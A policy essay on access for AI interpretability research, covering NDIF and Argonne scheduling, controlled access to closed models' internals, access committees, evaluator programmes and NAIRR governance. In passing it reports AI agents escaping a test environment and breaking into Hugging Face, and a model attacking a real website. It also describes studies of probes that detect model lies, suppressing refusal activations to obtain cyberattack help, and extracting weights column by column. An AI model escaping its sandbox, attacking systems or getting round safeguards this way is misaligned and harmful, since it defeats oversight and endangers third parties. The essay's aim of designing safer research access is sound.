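Argonne's service is meant to let scientists use AI models on their own data, and it does not appear to expose the models' internals. ALCF, the Argonne computing centre that runs it, documents chat, text completion, image tools, batch processing and embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text), but no way to read or change activations inside a layer. The service began running in July 2024 and officially launched in 2026, when researchers at eight other national laboratories could also use it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Argonne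 launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service*.

The software's design supports the same conclusion, because the server runs only functions that administrators have registered in advance (Tanikanti, Côté and colleagues, 2025, *FIRST*). This keeps out malicious code but also prevents users from adding their own experiments.

Argonne publishes a rule for model slots, and NDIF could copy much of it. ALCF reserves ten machines for the service on Sophia, the main cluster it runs on. Five keep popular models loaded all the time, and the other five rotate through models that users request. A rotating model can stay loaded for up to 24 hours, but the service unloads it after two hours without use. Users can see which models are live, starting, queued or offline before they send a request. They write to the support staff if they want a new model, a longer run or a private copy.

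Argonne also separates bulk work from conversation. Users need an ALCF allocation to submit a batch file, which can hold up to 150,000 requests. The distinction is useful because 49 batches accounted for 4.6 million of the 8.7 million requests that 76 users sent in the first ten months. If a service judged a model's popularity by the number of requests, the result would mostly reflect a few large jobs.

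### A queue for short experiments

A service like NDIF should let anyone eligible run short experiments without review. Fair-share scheduling, which lowers the priority of recent heavy users, can set the order in which the experiments run. It should measure use in GPU-seconds rather than requests, because a session with a whole training loop is a single request.

The queue also needs a time limit, because fair-share only chooses which request starts next and does nothing about one that is already running. When the server handles one request at a time in order of arrival, and requests arrive at random, the average wait is

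*r*/(1 − *r*) × (average squared length) / (2 × average length),

where *r* is again the fraction of time that the machine is busy. If every experiment takes three seconds and the machine is busy 80% of the time, the average wait is six seconds. Now suppose that 1% of requests are ten-minute sessions and the machine is still busy 80% of the time. The average wait rises to over 13 minutes.

A limit of one minute per request would prevent most of this. Users could run longer sessions at night or on a second copy of the model, or split them into shorter requests and save their progress in between.

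The National Research Platform's *Fair Use Policy* is simpler. It limits each user of the language models on the platform's shared, non-profit cluster to between 2 and 16 simultaneous requests, depending on the model. People who need more can arrange it with the administrators in advance. The platform was not yet enforcing the limits automatically, and relied on users to report slow service. That may be enough for a small community, but a cap on simultaneous requests wouldn't stop one very long session from blocking a server that handles requests one at a time.

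Multiple accounts are less of a worry on NDIF than on some clusters because users must register through CILogon. It lets them sign in with their institution's credentials, and most people have only one or two such logins.

### Brief review for dedicated runs

Some work doesn't fit in a shared queue. A group needs its own copy of the model for a while if it has to retrain the model's weights, use an operation that isn't on the approved list, or finish by a certain date.

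The review should be very short. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, a full day on the eight-H200 machine is worth $384. If careful selection raised that value by 10%, the review should cost at most $38, which pays for less than an hour of a scientist's time.

The rental price doesn't include the loss to other users, though. NDIF has only one such machine, so a group that takes it for a day takes the largest models away from everyone else. The reviewer should therefore focus on how many people the run would displace and whether it could be done elsewhere, such as on a NAIRR machine. One staff member could decide most cases within a week from a one-page request, and consult an outside scientist about any run that would take the largest models offline for more than a day.

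### A published rule for model slots

Choosing which models stay loaded is harder, because the choice affects people who never apply for anything. Choosing the models with the most users is a flawed approach, because people can't use a model that isn't loaded, so past usage favours models that already have slots. Comparing usage per gigabyte would also favour small models nearly every time, but a service like NDIF is most valuable for models that a university can't easily run itself.

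A better procedure could work like this.

1. Staff group models by the hardware they need, and compare each model only with others in its group.
2. Every three months they count how many different researchers used or requested each model, including models that were not loaded.
3. The most wanted models in each group stay loaded, and at least one slot in each group rotates on demand.
4. A newly released model can have a one-month trial, since it has no record yet.
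5. Staff publish the counts and give 60 days' notice before they withdraw a model that was always available.

The notice matters because a researcher halfway through a study can't switch to another model and keep the earlier results comparable. It also makes the service somewhat less flexible, since an outdated model may keep its slot for two months after most people have lost interest.

Counting researchers equally would also let forty students doing the same class exercise outweigh three people close to an important result. Staff could count a class as one user, or reserve a slot for it during class hours. The three researchers would have to rely on the rotating slot or request a dedicated run.

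NDIF has only one slot for the largest models, so a calendar would work better than loading them on demand. If 30 researchers want Llama 405B and 20 want DeepSeek R1, Llama could be loaded for three days in every five. Researchers could then plan around the dates, and no one could unload a model that others were using just by requesting a different one.

### Three users

Suppose a student wants to train a probe to find out whether the 70-billion-parameter Llama internally distinguishes true statements from false ones, using 500 statements. In batches of 32, the statements take 16 passes through the model. NDIF needed 2.4 seconds per batch in the benchmarks, so the passes would take about 38 seconds in total. The student saves one layer's activations at the end of each statement, about 8 MB altogether, and trains the probe on a laptop. The open queue handles this well, and requiring an application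 would waste time.

A team wants to sweep all 80 layers of the same model, patching each at 20 positions in the text. This takes 1,600 runs for each batch of 32 prompts, so 50 batches take 80,000 runs and about 53 hours of computing. Each run is short, so the team can send them separately and let fair-share scheduling fit them in when nobody else is waiting. If other users keep the model busy half the time, the sweep takes between four and five days.

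Only a deadline would justify a dedicated copy. A reviewer should first ask whether the team has tried attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of many patches from a few passes. The team could then run the full test on the most promising layers. Since 80,000 runs is far beyond the break-even point of 114, the team might do better with an ordinary allocation of GPU-hours.

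The team should also have the server calculate each patch's effect and return only that number. Downloading every layer's activations for 1,600 prompts of 20 tokens each would transfer about 42 GB. Some participants in the German pilot waited up to 30 minutes for activation data, so the network can delay work even when the GPUs are free.

Three researchers want to study a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on Southeast Asian languages. Too few people want the model for it to ever get a permanent slot, but it needs only 140 GB of memory, which fits on one of the machines with four A40s (192 GB). If that machine has a rotating slot, the group may wait 15 minutes for the model to load and can then use it for the rest of the day. Staff should check any code that comes with the model before running it alongside other people's experiments.

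A 400-billion-parameter model would be much harder to accommodate, because only the H200 machine can hold it. Booking that machine for one day a fortnight would take away about 7% of its regular users' time. Loading the model and restoring the usual one would take about 20 minutes of that day. The group should debug its code on a small model first, which is easy because the same NNsight code can run on a local machine. If the group leaves its booked day unused, it should lose its next booking.

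If the model has more than about 564 billion parameters at two bytes each, its weights alone exceed the H200 machine's memory, and the group would have to use a compressed version or find a larger machine.

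## Could researchers study the internals of closed models under controlled access?

NDIF can load a model only if the owner has published its weights. The companies with the strongest models keep their weights secret, and they do not release some models at all. In test scores plotted by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues in 2024, the models that interpretability researchers studied trailed the best closed models by more than they trailed the best open-weight ones.

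Genome databases let approved people work on sensitive data where it is stored, as a compromise between publishing the files and withholding them. AI researchers have proposed similar access to closed models since at least 2022.

### From structured access to research access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes how developers can allow "controlled, arm's length interactions" with an AI system instead of handing out copies, so that people can use its safe capabilities without the dangerous ones spreading. A commercial chatbot is a shallow form of structured access, since the company can set rules, watch for misuse and close accounts.

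Researchers then asked for interfaces that go deeper. Bucknall and Trager (2023) looked at the methods AI researchers use and proposed a research interface that shows more than the commercial ones do. Casper and colleagues put their conclusion in a title, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). The usual three levels, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, define them, are:

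- Black-box: the researcher sends inputs and reads outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning.
- Grey-box: the researcher also sees some internals, such as certain activations or the probabilities the model gives to possible next words.
- White-box: the researcher can use everything, including gradients, and can train the model further.

Researchers can count how often a model gives dangerous advice with only black-box access. To find out which part of the model produced the advice, they have to read and change its activations, as in activation patching. They need gradients for attribution patching, and they must be able to train the model to test whether a safeguard survives further training.

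### How much do internals add?

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how access, data and compute affect three auditing tasks. For each task, they trained a probe to do the audit and varied how much of the model the probe could see, how many queries it got and how large it was.

The most relevant task was lie detection in four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models had answered true-or-false questions, sometimes under instructions to deceive, and the probe had to identify the lies without access to those instructions. The score below is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe 1.

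| What the probe had | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no activations | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, activations from one layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, activations from one layer | 0.98 |

The single layer nearest the output provided nearly all of the benefit. Each additional layer added 0.01 or less on average, though Mistral's model kept improving with more layers.

Another task was to detect a dishonest developer, who sometimes reported a small classifier's answer to a different input, chosen to look plausible. A probe that saw only the final answers did no better than chance, however many queries it made. It did better when it also saw the model's raw score, and better still when it saw activations, including those nearest the input. For the third task, estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups, more queries and a larger probe helped much more than access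 to internals did.

So an access committee could reasonably ask which layers a study needs and refuse access to the rest. But these tests only involved reading activations. A researcher who wants to know what causes a lie also has to change them, probably in many layers.

The lie detectors were also much weaker on new kinds of lies than the table suggests. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The probe for Meta's Llama scored 0.49 on one kind of lie, in which a model facing a harmful request picks an answer it wouldn't normally give. Access to internals therefore isn't yet enough to build a general lie detector, which is a reason to let more researchers work on the problem.

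### Bau's neutral host

David Bau, who leads NDIF, proposed extending its approach to closed models in a short July 2024 memo, *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024). In his view, closed models keep outsiders from finding problems, while nobody can recall an open-weight model once people start to misuse it. His example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose published weights people used to make sexual images of children.

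Under his proposal, the owner would place the model with a host that competes with neither the owner nor the users. Researchers would send experiments to the host, much as they do with NDIF now, and get back results but never the weights. Contracts would forbid extracting the weights, and limits on outgoing data would make extraction slow and easy to notice. In the memo, NDIF's service for open-weight models is the pilot, and closed models would come later.

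A neutral host also helps guard against the dishonest developer in Goyal and colleagues' test. If the developer runs the service, researchers have to trust that the answers come from the model under study and not from a better-behaved one. An independent host can check which file it loaded, but it still has to trust that the developer supplied the right one.

The drawback is that a second organisation now holds the weights. A company could avoid this by running the same interface on its own machines, but then it could watch every experiment and would know its critics' findings in advance.

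### Copying a trillion parameters at 10 GB a day

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 trillion bytes, or 2 TB. Suppose the host lets 10 GB leave the service each day. (Bau doesn't name a figure, so this one is only an illustration.) Copying the model would take

2,000 GB / 10 GB a day = 200 days.

That assumes the thief gets the whole day's allowance, in which case every other user would notice that their downloads had stopped. More generally,

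days = (parameters × bytes per parameter) / (daily limit × thief's share of it).

A thief who took only 10% of the traffic to avoid notice would need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, by which time the model would be badly out of date.

The calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. The limit has to cover the whole service, because 100 accounts that could each download 10 GB a day would together finish in two days. A thief might also accept a less precise copy. At half a byte per parameter, the file shrinks to 500 GB, which takes 50 days to download at the full rate. The limit also doesn't protect against someone who breaks into the server or bribes an employee.

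It does stop a trick that a ban on downloading weights would not prevent. Inside a layer, the model multiplies a list of activations by a grid of weights. If a user sets the first activation to 1 and the others to 0, the output is the first column of the grid. Setting only the second to 1 gives the second column, and so on until the user has the whole grid without opening the file. But every weight still has to leave the service as a number, so this takes as long as copying the file.

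Ordinary research should fit under such a limit. One layer's activations for 3,000 transcripts, averaged over each reply, come to about 49 MB for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, or 0.5% of one day's allowance. But downloading every layer's activations for 1,600 short prompts, as in the sweep described earlier, would use more than four days' allowance, so the team would have to calculate its results on the server.

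The limit gives almost no protection when the output is text. A billion tokens take up about 4 GB, and somebody could use them to train an imitation of the model. Commercial customers can already do this, so research access adds little danger if the host also limits how much text each user can generate.

Misuse needs even less data, because a harmful reply might fit in a few kilobytes. A user who can change activations may be able to suppress the ones that make a model refuse, then ask for help with a cyberattack. The host would need to log prompts and interventions, screen outputs, and perhaps require a second person to approve experiments that weaken a safeguard. Screening will sometimes block legitimate work, because safety researchers also study refusals.

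### Borrowing the genome procedure

Someone has to enforce the limits on data and decide who gets access. Most of the process can be copied from the procedure for sensitive genome data.

| Part | Genome data | A closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies | A senior researcher, with an official of their institution | The same, with conflicts of interest disclosed |
| Who judges | A data access committee | A committee that neither the owner nor its rivals control |
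| Permitted purposes | Those the participants consented to | A published list, such as testing safeguards or looking for hidden goals |
| Environment | An approved computer system or a hosted platform | A remote service that never releases the weights |
| Audit | Yearly reports, and logs on hosted platforms | Logs of every experiment, checked for signs of copying |
| Sanctions | Loss of access | Loss of access, and damages for deliberate copying |
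| Publication | Open, and UK Biobank also wants results returned | Open, after a short check for security secrets |

The committee's job would be harder than that of a genome committee, which can use participants' consent to decide what to allow. For a model, somebody would have to write the list of permitted purposes. *Beyond Release* (2025) warns that choosing people by priority fields of expertise may shut out contributions that nobody foresaw, so the list should probably be broad. A loaded model also has limited capacity, unlike a dataset, so approved researchers would still need a queue and a rule for dedicated runs.

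The deeper problem is that a committee controlling access to a closed model would protect the model's owner, whereas genome committees protect the people described in the data. The owner has secrets worth protecting, but it may also want to avoid criticism and could disguise that as a concern about secrecy. A company that expects a study of deception to embarrass it could call the experiment a security risk, or delay its review of the paper until the model is off the market.

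Contracts already give companies control over what outside assessors publish. The sample terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require assessors to get written approval before they publish. They also treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it has approved several reports, but readers can't tell whether it discouraged others.

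A better rule would let the owner object only on listed grounds and by a deadline, and someone else would make the decision. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) goes further, proposing that regulators run the access tiers instead of developers.

### A legal precedent in Europe

The European Union has a rule of this kind for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request non-public data from them. A national regulator judges each application. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, publish their results free of charge and show that they can keep the data secure. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health, or how platforms respond to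 those risks.

A platform has 15 days to ask for a change, and can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if releasing them would seriously endanger its security or its confidential information, including trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides.

The results so far are mixed. The route for non-public data opened on 29 October 2025, three years after the law passed, which would be a very long wait in AI. Enforcement began with a simpler duty, to let researchers use data that are already public. In October 2025 the European Commission reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made even this too burdensome. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. A legal right to access is evidently not enough without a regulator willing to enforce it.

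Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act probably wouldn't cover the internals of most closed models, since it applies to large platforms and was written to give access to their data. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more relevant. Companies that sign it agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something "more innovative". Charnock and colleagues place white-box access in the "more innovative" category, so a company could plausibly comply while offering much less.

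### What companies offered in 2025 and 2026

Outside access to internals was "highly limited" in January 2026, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), and even ordinary access depended on developers' discretion. OpenAI's 2025 account of its external testing lists early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards and, for some testers, the model's written reasoning, but it doesn't mention activations or weights. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report that year, the non-public evidence it used was internal documents, written answers and interviews. Testing time was also limited, with two outside teams getting less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues.

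Access widened after OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a test environment in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that in the only outside investigation, three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved. In September, leaders of several AI companies promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

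| Company and evaluator | Terms | What the evaluator can study |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people with company laptops and office space | Internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk staff |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems |
| OpenAI and METR | Two planned assessments | Versions and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and its monitoring |
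| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks on site | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Interpretability researchers placed in the company | Model internals |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all its safety evidence because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, including model architecture.

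Only the Goodfire arrangement is plainly about internals, though METR's access at Anthropic may include them, given the tools it shares with staff. Under OpenAI's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire turned down such an offer, which would be some evidence of independence. A committee modelled on the genome committees would still want the relationship disclosed.

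Critics say OpenAI's programme falls short of the promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale complained that assessors have narrow scopes and no access to the company's internal chat. Von Arx added that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

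Government testers also depend on company consent. OpenAI's work with the American and British government AI institutes began with voluntary agreements, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025).

Unlike at a user facility, in all these programmes the company picks the evaluator and negotiates the questions, so university researchers have nowhere to send a proposal. This arrangement may be right for judging whether a company is managing its risks, which requires documents and interviews as well as a model. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments for this purpose, with detailed reports at least quarterly. For basic research on how models work, a published call for proposals and a remote interface would admit far more researchers while giving each of them much less access to the company.

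### Security, secrets and cost

Developers' most serious objection is security. Every outside team gives attackers another target, and evaluators have had security problems. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. OpenAI described an outside cybersecurity test in which a configuration error connected the test environment to the internet and a model attacked a real website, apparently treating it as part of the exercise.

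These cases support strict controls more than a ban on outside access, since OpenAI's own staff were running the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, permissions limited to what each person needs, and records of everything users do. A remote interface is also safer than giving evaluators a copy of the model, because someone who steals a researcher's password gets only a monitored account with a download limit.

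Trade secrets are harder to protect. The length of a list of activations reveals the width of a layer, and even next-word probabilities can reveal something about a model's size and design. An evaluator who works for several companies might also carry know-how between them without meaning to.

A host could protect a closed model partly by returning less data to researchers. Goyal and colleagues' probes detected familiar lies very well using only compressed activations, produced by a random projection that mixes a layer's thousands of numbers into 256. A host could run this projection on its server, which would hide the layer's width and reduce the data for 3,000 transcripts to about 1.5 MB. The method suits probes but not studies of individual neurons, for which researchers would have to know more about the model and sign a stricter agreement.

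Redaction is the usual alternative, and it can remove most of the evidence readers need to check a finding. METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to say what kind of evidence was missing, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right as essential. Any access agreement should include such a right so that readers can discount conclusions that rest on hidden evidence.

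A trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter would just fit on two machines with eight H200 GPUs each. At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, a separate research copy would cost $768 a day, or about $280,000 a year. Staff would probably cost more, because somebody has to adapt the model to a research interface, vet users and read the logs. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that companies may lack people with the time or experience to set up the safeguards, and suggest standard terms and a single liaison to reduce the work. A public programme could pay for the host and the committee, leaving the company to supply the model and some engineering help.

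A cautious company could start with a model it no longer sells. The model's weights would be less valuable to a thief, and rivals would learn less from its design, but researchers could still study a stronger model than many they use now. Their findings might not hold for newer models, so the company would have to add those once the controls had been shown to work.

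## Who decides what a facility is for, and who is left out?

A company that owns a closed model decides what outsiders may study in it, chooses which outsiders get access, and handles their complaints. Public facilities usually give these jobs to different people.

| Decision | James Webb Space Telescope | NAIRR |
|---|---|---|
| What the facility is for | The American, European and Canadian space agencies | NSF and other federal agencies, under White House direction |
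| Whose request succeeds | An allocation committee recommends, and STScI's director decides | Reviewers judge requests, then a committee of suppliers matches them to machines |
| Who speaks for users | A committee of appointed scientists | A forum with an elected board, which the new operations centre must set up |

Webb's users' committee has 10 to 14 members. STScI's director and NASA's senior scientist for the telescope choose them and appoint the chair, according to STScI's *JWST Users Committee (JSTUC)*. Astronomers can nominate themselves but don't vote. The committee sets its own agenda, and its advice is awkward to ignore because NASA, the European Space Agency (ESA) and the public can read its reports, but the advice isn't binding.

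It is hard to tell how much influence the committee has. In August 2020 it discussed a letter from astronomers worried about the timetable for Webb's first competition, and the agencies consulted it before settling the schedule, according to ESA's *Announcement Archive*. European members wrote on the ESA/Hubble site that the agencies clearly take its input seriously, but people who give their time to a committee are likely to believe that. The committee has since made recommendations on a hybrid form of distributed peer review, on generative AI and on very large proposals (STScI's *The Report from the 20th JSTUC Meeting Is Now Available*), and astronomers will have better evidence of its influence when they see which of these STScI adopts.

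One weakness is that the same STScI office runs the allocation committees, coordinates the review of director's time and convenes the users' committee. Astronomers who dislike how that office runs the competition therefore complain through a body it organises.

Users will elect the board of NAIRR's User Forum, which should make it more independent, although NSF's call for bids has the operations centre design the forum's initial structure. The forum's job is to share good practice and give feedback on users' needs and how well the service runs. A separate steering committee, on which federal agencies have seats, can influence strategy. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research*, a 2024 NSF workshop report, recommended standing governance and advisory groups for national AI resources, but NSF says only that it may form an advisory board. NAIRR's elected representatives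 may therefore have less say over policy than Webb's appointed ones.

### Time set aside for builders, directors and partners

Some of Webb's observing time never went through open competition. NASA's *Allocation of Guaranteed Observing Time to Scientists Selected Under AO 01-OSS-05* (2010) guaranteed 4,020 hours to instrument teams and other scientists who had worked on the mission, about half of what astronomers won in all of Cycle 5. The NIRCam and NIRSpec instrument teams got 900 hours each.

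Supporters of guaranteed time usually argue that building an instrument takes years in which a scientist publishes little, so few good people would do it without a reward. But guaranteed time also lets insiders use a new telescope first, when the easiest discoveries are still available. NASA limited this advantage by capping guaranteed time at 49% of the hours in Cycle 1, 33% in Cycle 2 and 10% in Cycle 3. The teams had to use their guaranteed time within about 30 months of the end of commissioning.

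STScI's director used some discretionary time on JWST to benefit astronomers beyond the teams that received it. ESA's *JWST Director's Discretionary Early Release Science* (2017) describes a plan to give up to 500 hours to as many as 15 teams, which would produce early datasets for other astronomers to learn from. An ordinary competition might not have produced these datasets, since each team would have asked for whatever suited its own research. Astronomers can still apply for director's time separately from the annual round. STScI's *The 19th Meeting of the JWST Users Committee (JSTUC)* shows that the committee discussed changes to the policy on director's time in December 2025, so the director's discretion gets some outside scrutiny.

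Partner countries have a different kind of guarantee, a minimum share of observing time that NASA agreed to in return for their contributions. ESA supplied NIRSpec, the optics of another instrument, the rocket and some of the staff, and Canada supplied an instrument. STScI's *JWST Proposal Submission Policies* sets out the minimum shares, and the table compares these minimums with the Cycle 5 results that Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz report.

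| Partner | Agreed minimum | Cycle 5 hours | Cycle 5 share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESA member states | 15% | 2,125 | 26.5% |
| Canada | 5% | 445 | 5.6% |

European astronomers have not needed the guarantee, and they won 30% of the observing time in Cycle 1 as well. Canada's margin is thin. Its nine programmes average 49 hours each, so with one fewer it would have had 4.9% of the time, just under its minimum. That wouldn't have broken the agreement, because the minimum applies to the average over the telescope's lifetime.

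Reviewers ignore nationality, and STScI says the normal selection process is meeting both minimums. The guarantee therefore matters only if a partner falls short, and other astronomers lose nothing to it in a normal year. How much they would lose if STScI had to make up a shortfall is less clear, since it doesn't say what it would do if a partner missed its minimum for several years running.

### How NAIRR's priorities changed

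NAIRR has no such agreements, and its priorities have moved quickly. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI gave NSF 90 days to launch the pilot, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. The pilot's first call for requests took its theme from the order, asking for work on testing AI systems, making them more reliable and interpretable, protecting them from attack and keeping them in line with society's values. The pilot would consider other subjects "secondarily".

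| Call | How it described safety work | Place among the priorities |
|---|---|---|
| First call, 2024 | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | The central theme |
| May 2024 | AI safety, reliability, security and privacy | One of 13 focus areas |
| September 2025 and January 2026 | AI interpretability, security and trust | Part of one of six focus areas |

ALCF's *NAIRR Program* reproduces the May 2024 list, which also included cancer treatment, farming, manufacturing and climate. So safety lost its central place within months, under the same administration that had put it there.

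The later change is harder to interpret. Interpretability, security and trust now share a focus area with AI methods for scientific discovery, and the word "safety" no longer appears. But the list of focus areas is shorter and includes interpretability, which the May 2024 list did not. NSF's wording of the programme's overall goals has changed similarly. In 2024 they included "advancing safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". By April 2025 Antypas listed "public trust in AI" instead, and that September NSF's call for bids used "AI interpretability, security, and trust".

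These lists matter because reviewers assess how well each project fits them. Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of awards that would show whether safety researchers now get less. Even the first 35 awards, made under the safety theme, included projects on permafrost, aquatic science and farm pests, according to DOE's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024). Two of the five projects that NSF highlighted in 2026 concerned the security or inner workings of AI models, one of them NDIF. But agencies pick highlights for publicity, so they are weak evidence about the other 600 or so teams NSF had supported by then.

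NAIRR publishes every project's title and abstract, so checking this would take fairly little work. If two people each classified 800 abstracts at five minutes per abstract, each would need about 67 hours. They would also need to know what researchers applied for, because a fall in safety awards could reflect a fall in safety requests.

### A reserved share for AI safety?

An estimate from before NAIRR gives some idea of how much public money safety work gets without special protection. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, sampled grants from NSF's computing directorate for 2018 to 2022. Its paper *Trust Issues* estimates that 10–15% of the directorate's AI funding went to trustworthy AI, a broad category that includes privacy and fairness. About 6% went to robustness, meaning work to make models reliable in unfamiliar or hostile conditions, which leaves only 4–9%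 for everything else in the category, including interpretability.

Companies have less incentive to pay for safety research, which is one reason to reserve computing time for it. A company keeps most of the profit from a better product, whereas a discovery about how models deceive people also helps its competitors. Dividing time by demand doesn't correct for this. Review panels for the Webb telescope get hours in proportion to what astronomers request, and under a similar rule a small field would stay small however important it was. A written guarantee of time is also harder to drop than a focus area. NAIRR's focus areas changed twice in about two years, while Webb's partner shares have been fixed since before launch.

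The main drawback is that weaker projects may displace stronger ones. How often that happens depends on how many people apply. Suppose a programme has 1 million GPU-hours, receives requests for 3 million, and reserves 100,000 for safety.

| Hours requested for safety | Oversubscription in the reserve | Oversubscription elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 300,000 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 600,000 | 6.0 | 2.7 |

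In the first case, nearly every safety project gets in, including poor ones. In the second, the reserve makes little difference. In the third, the reserve hurts safety research if safety projects can compete only for the reserved hours. INCITE avoids this problem by letting early-career researchers win more than their reserved share.

It is also hard to decide what counts as safety research. A team that wants its medical-imaging model to make fewer mistakes could call that robustness research, and would have good reason to if reserved time were easier to win than time in the open competition. Other neglected fields would ask for their own reserves, and each one would leave less computing time for the open competition. Safety researchers may not even lack computing time, since many of their experiments need few GPUs.

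On balance, reserving a modest share of hours for safety projects seems worth trying if those projects can also compete for the remaining hours, a published list of research questions defines what qualifies, and unused reserved hours go to other users. The reserve could also shrink on a schedule, as the Webb builders' share did, which would force the programme to check whether the field still needs help.

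### Companies on the matching committee

The companies that supply NAIRR sit on its matching committee alongside the public centres. This is useful because the companies know what their machines can do and how much time is free, but it also lets them see what researchers are planning.

Dahan and colleagues describe an option to stay invisible to companies, which keeps a company from learning a rival's or critic's plans before the work begins. The secrecy is temporary because NAIRR publishes abstracts of the projects it supports.

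Hiding a request from companies doesn't help a team that needs something only a company has. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer access to their models through NAIRR. A team that wants free credits to look for flaws in an OpenAI model can't hide its request from OpenAI, so it would have to pay for ordinary access or study a different model. Avoiding companies may also mean a smaller award. According to Antypas, NAIRR made its largest computing awards in collaboration with industry and DOE. As of March 2025, 266 projects had support from agencies and 172 from industry, and some had both.

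Reviewers judge a request before the matching committee meets, so a supplier shouldn't be able to reject a project just because it is unwelcome. However, there doesn't seem to be a published rule on whether a supplier can decline an approved project, or whether its representative must step aside when the project concerns the supplier's own products. NAIRR could fix most of this by requiring suppliers to explain refusals and by publishing how often they refuse.

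Companies have more say in a newer track called Deep Partnerships, in which they work closely with the researchers. Microsoft offered up to $3.5 million in cloud credits for scientific problems such as drug discovery, according to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions*. Partners don't have complete control. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, received several proposals and needed approval from a NAIRR working group before it could start a project on removing personal details from medical records (OpenMined's *Two Years In*). Still, a company that chooses the topics sets part of the programme's purpose. Webb's instrument builders had a similar privilege, but NASA announced how many hours they would get and when the privilege would end more than a decade before the telescope launched.

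Companies can also stop contributing, whereas ESA could hardly have paused its contribution to Webb after launch. Three of NAIRR's six cloud suppliers had paused their offers by September 2025, according to Michael and Middelkoop, and had not resumed them by January 2026. They may have given out all they had promised, since ALCF's 2024 notice warned that some resources would leave the pilot once projects had claimed them. Either way, researchers who had built their work around one of those clouds couldn't count on getting more time there.

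### Residence, affiliation and staff money

Anyone in the world can apply to use Webb, and STScI doesn't require an employer's signature. But scientists in the three partner regions lead at least 232 of the 254 proposals accepted in Cycle 5, or 91%, presumably in part because most professional astronomers with the right training and funding work there.

NAIRR is much stricter, because everyone must work through an eligible American organisation. Citizenship matters only for a few resources, so an Indian student at a university in Ohio qualifies, while an American professor in Toronto does not. Under the 2024 rules, start-ups and small businesses needed a federal grant. Applicants also need an institutional email address, which excludes independent researchers. American taxpayers pay for NAIRR's machines, but they also paid for most of Webb, so funding alone doesn't justify the stricter rule.

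Lack of money for staff is a less visible barrier. When STScI accepts a Webb proposal, eligible American investigators can also get a grant if NASA has the funds, but Europeans and Canadians have to find funding in Europe or Canada. STScI has calculated the grant amounts by formula since Cycle 4, and a financial committee reviews the budgets.

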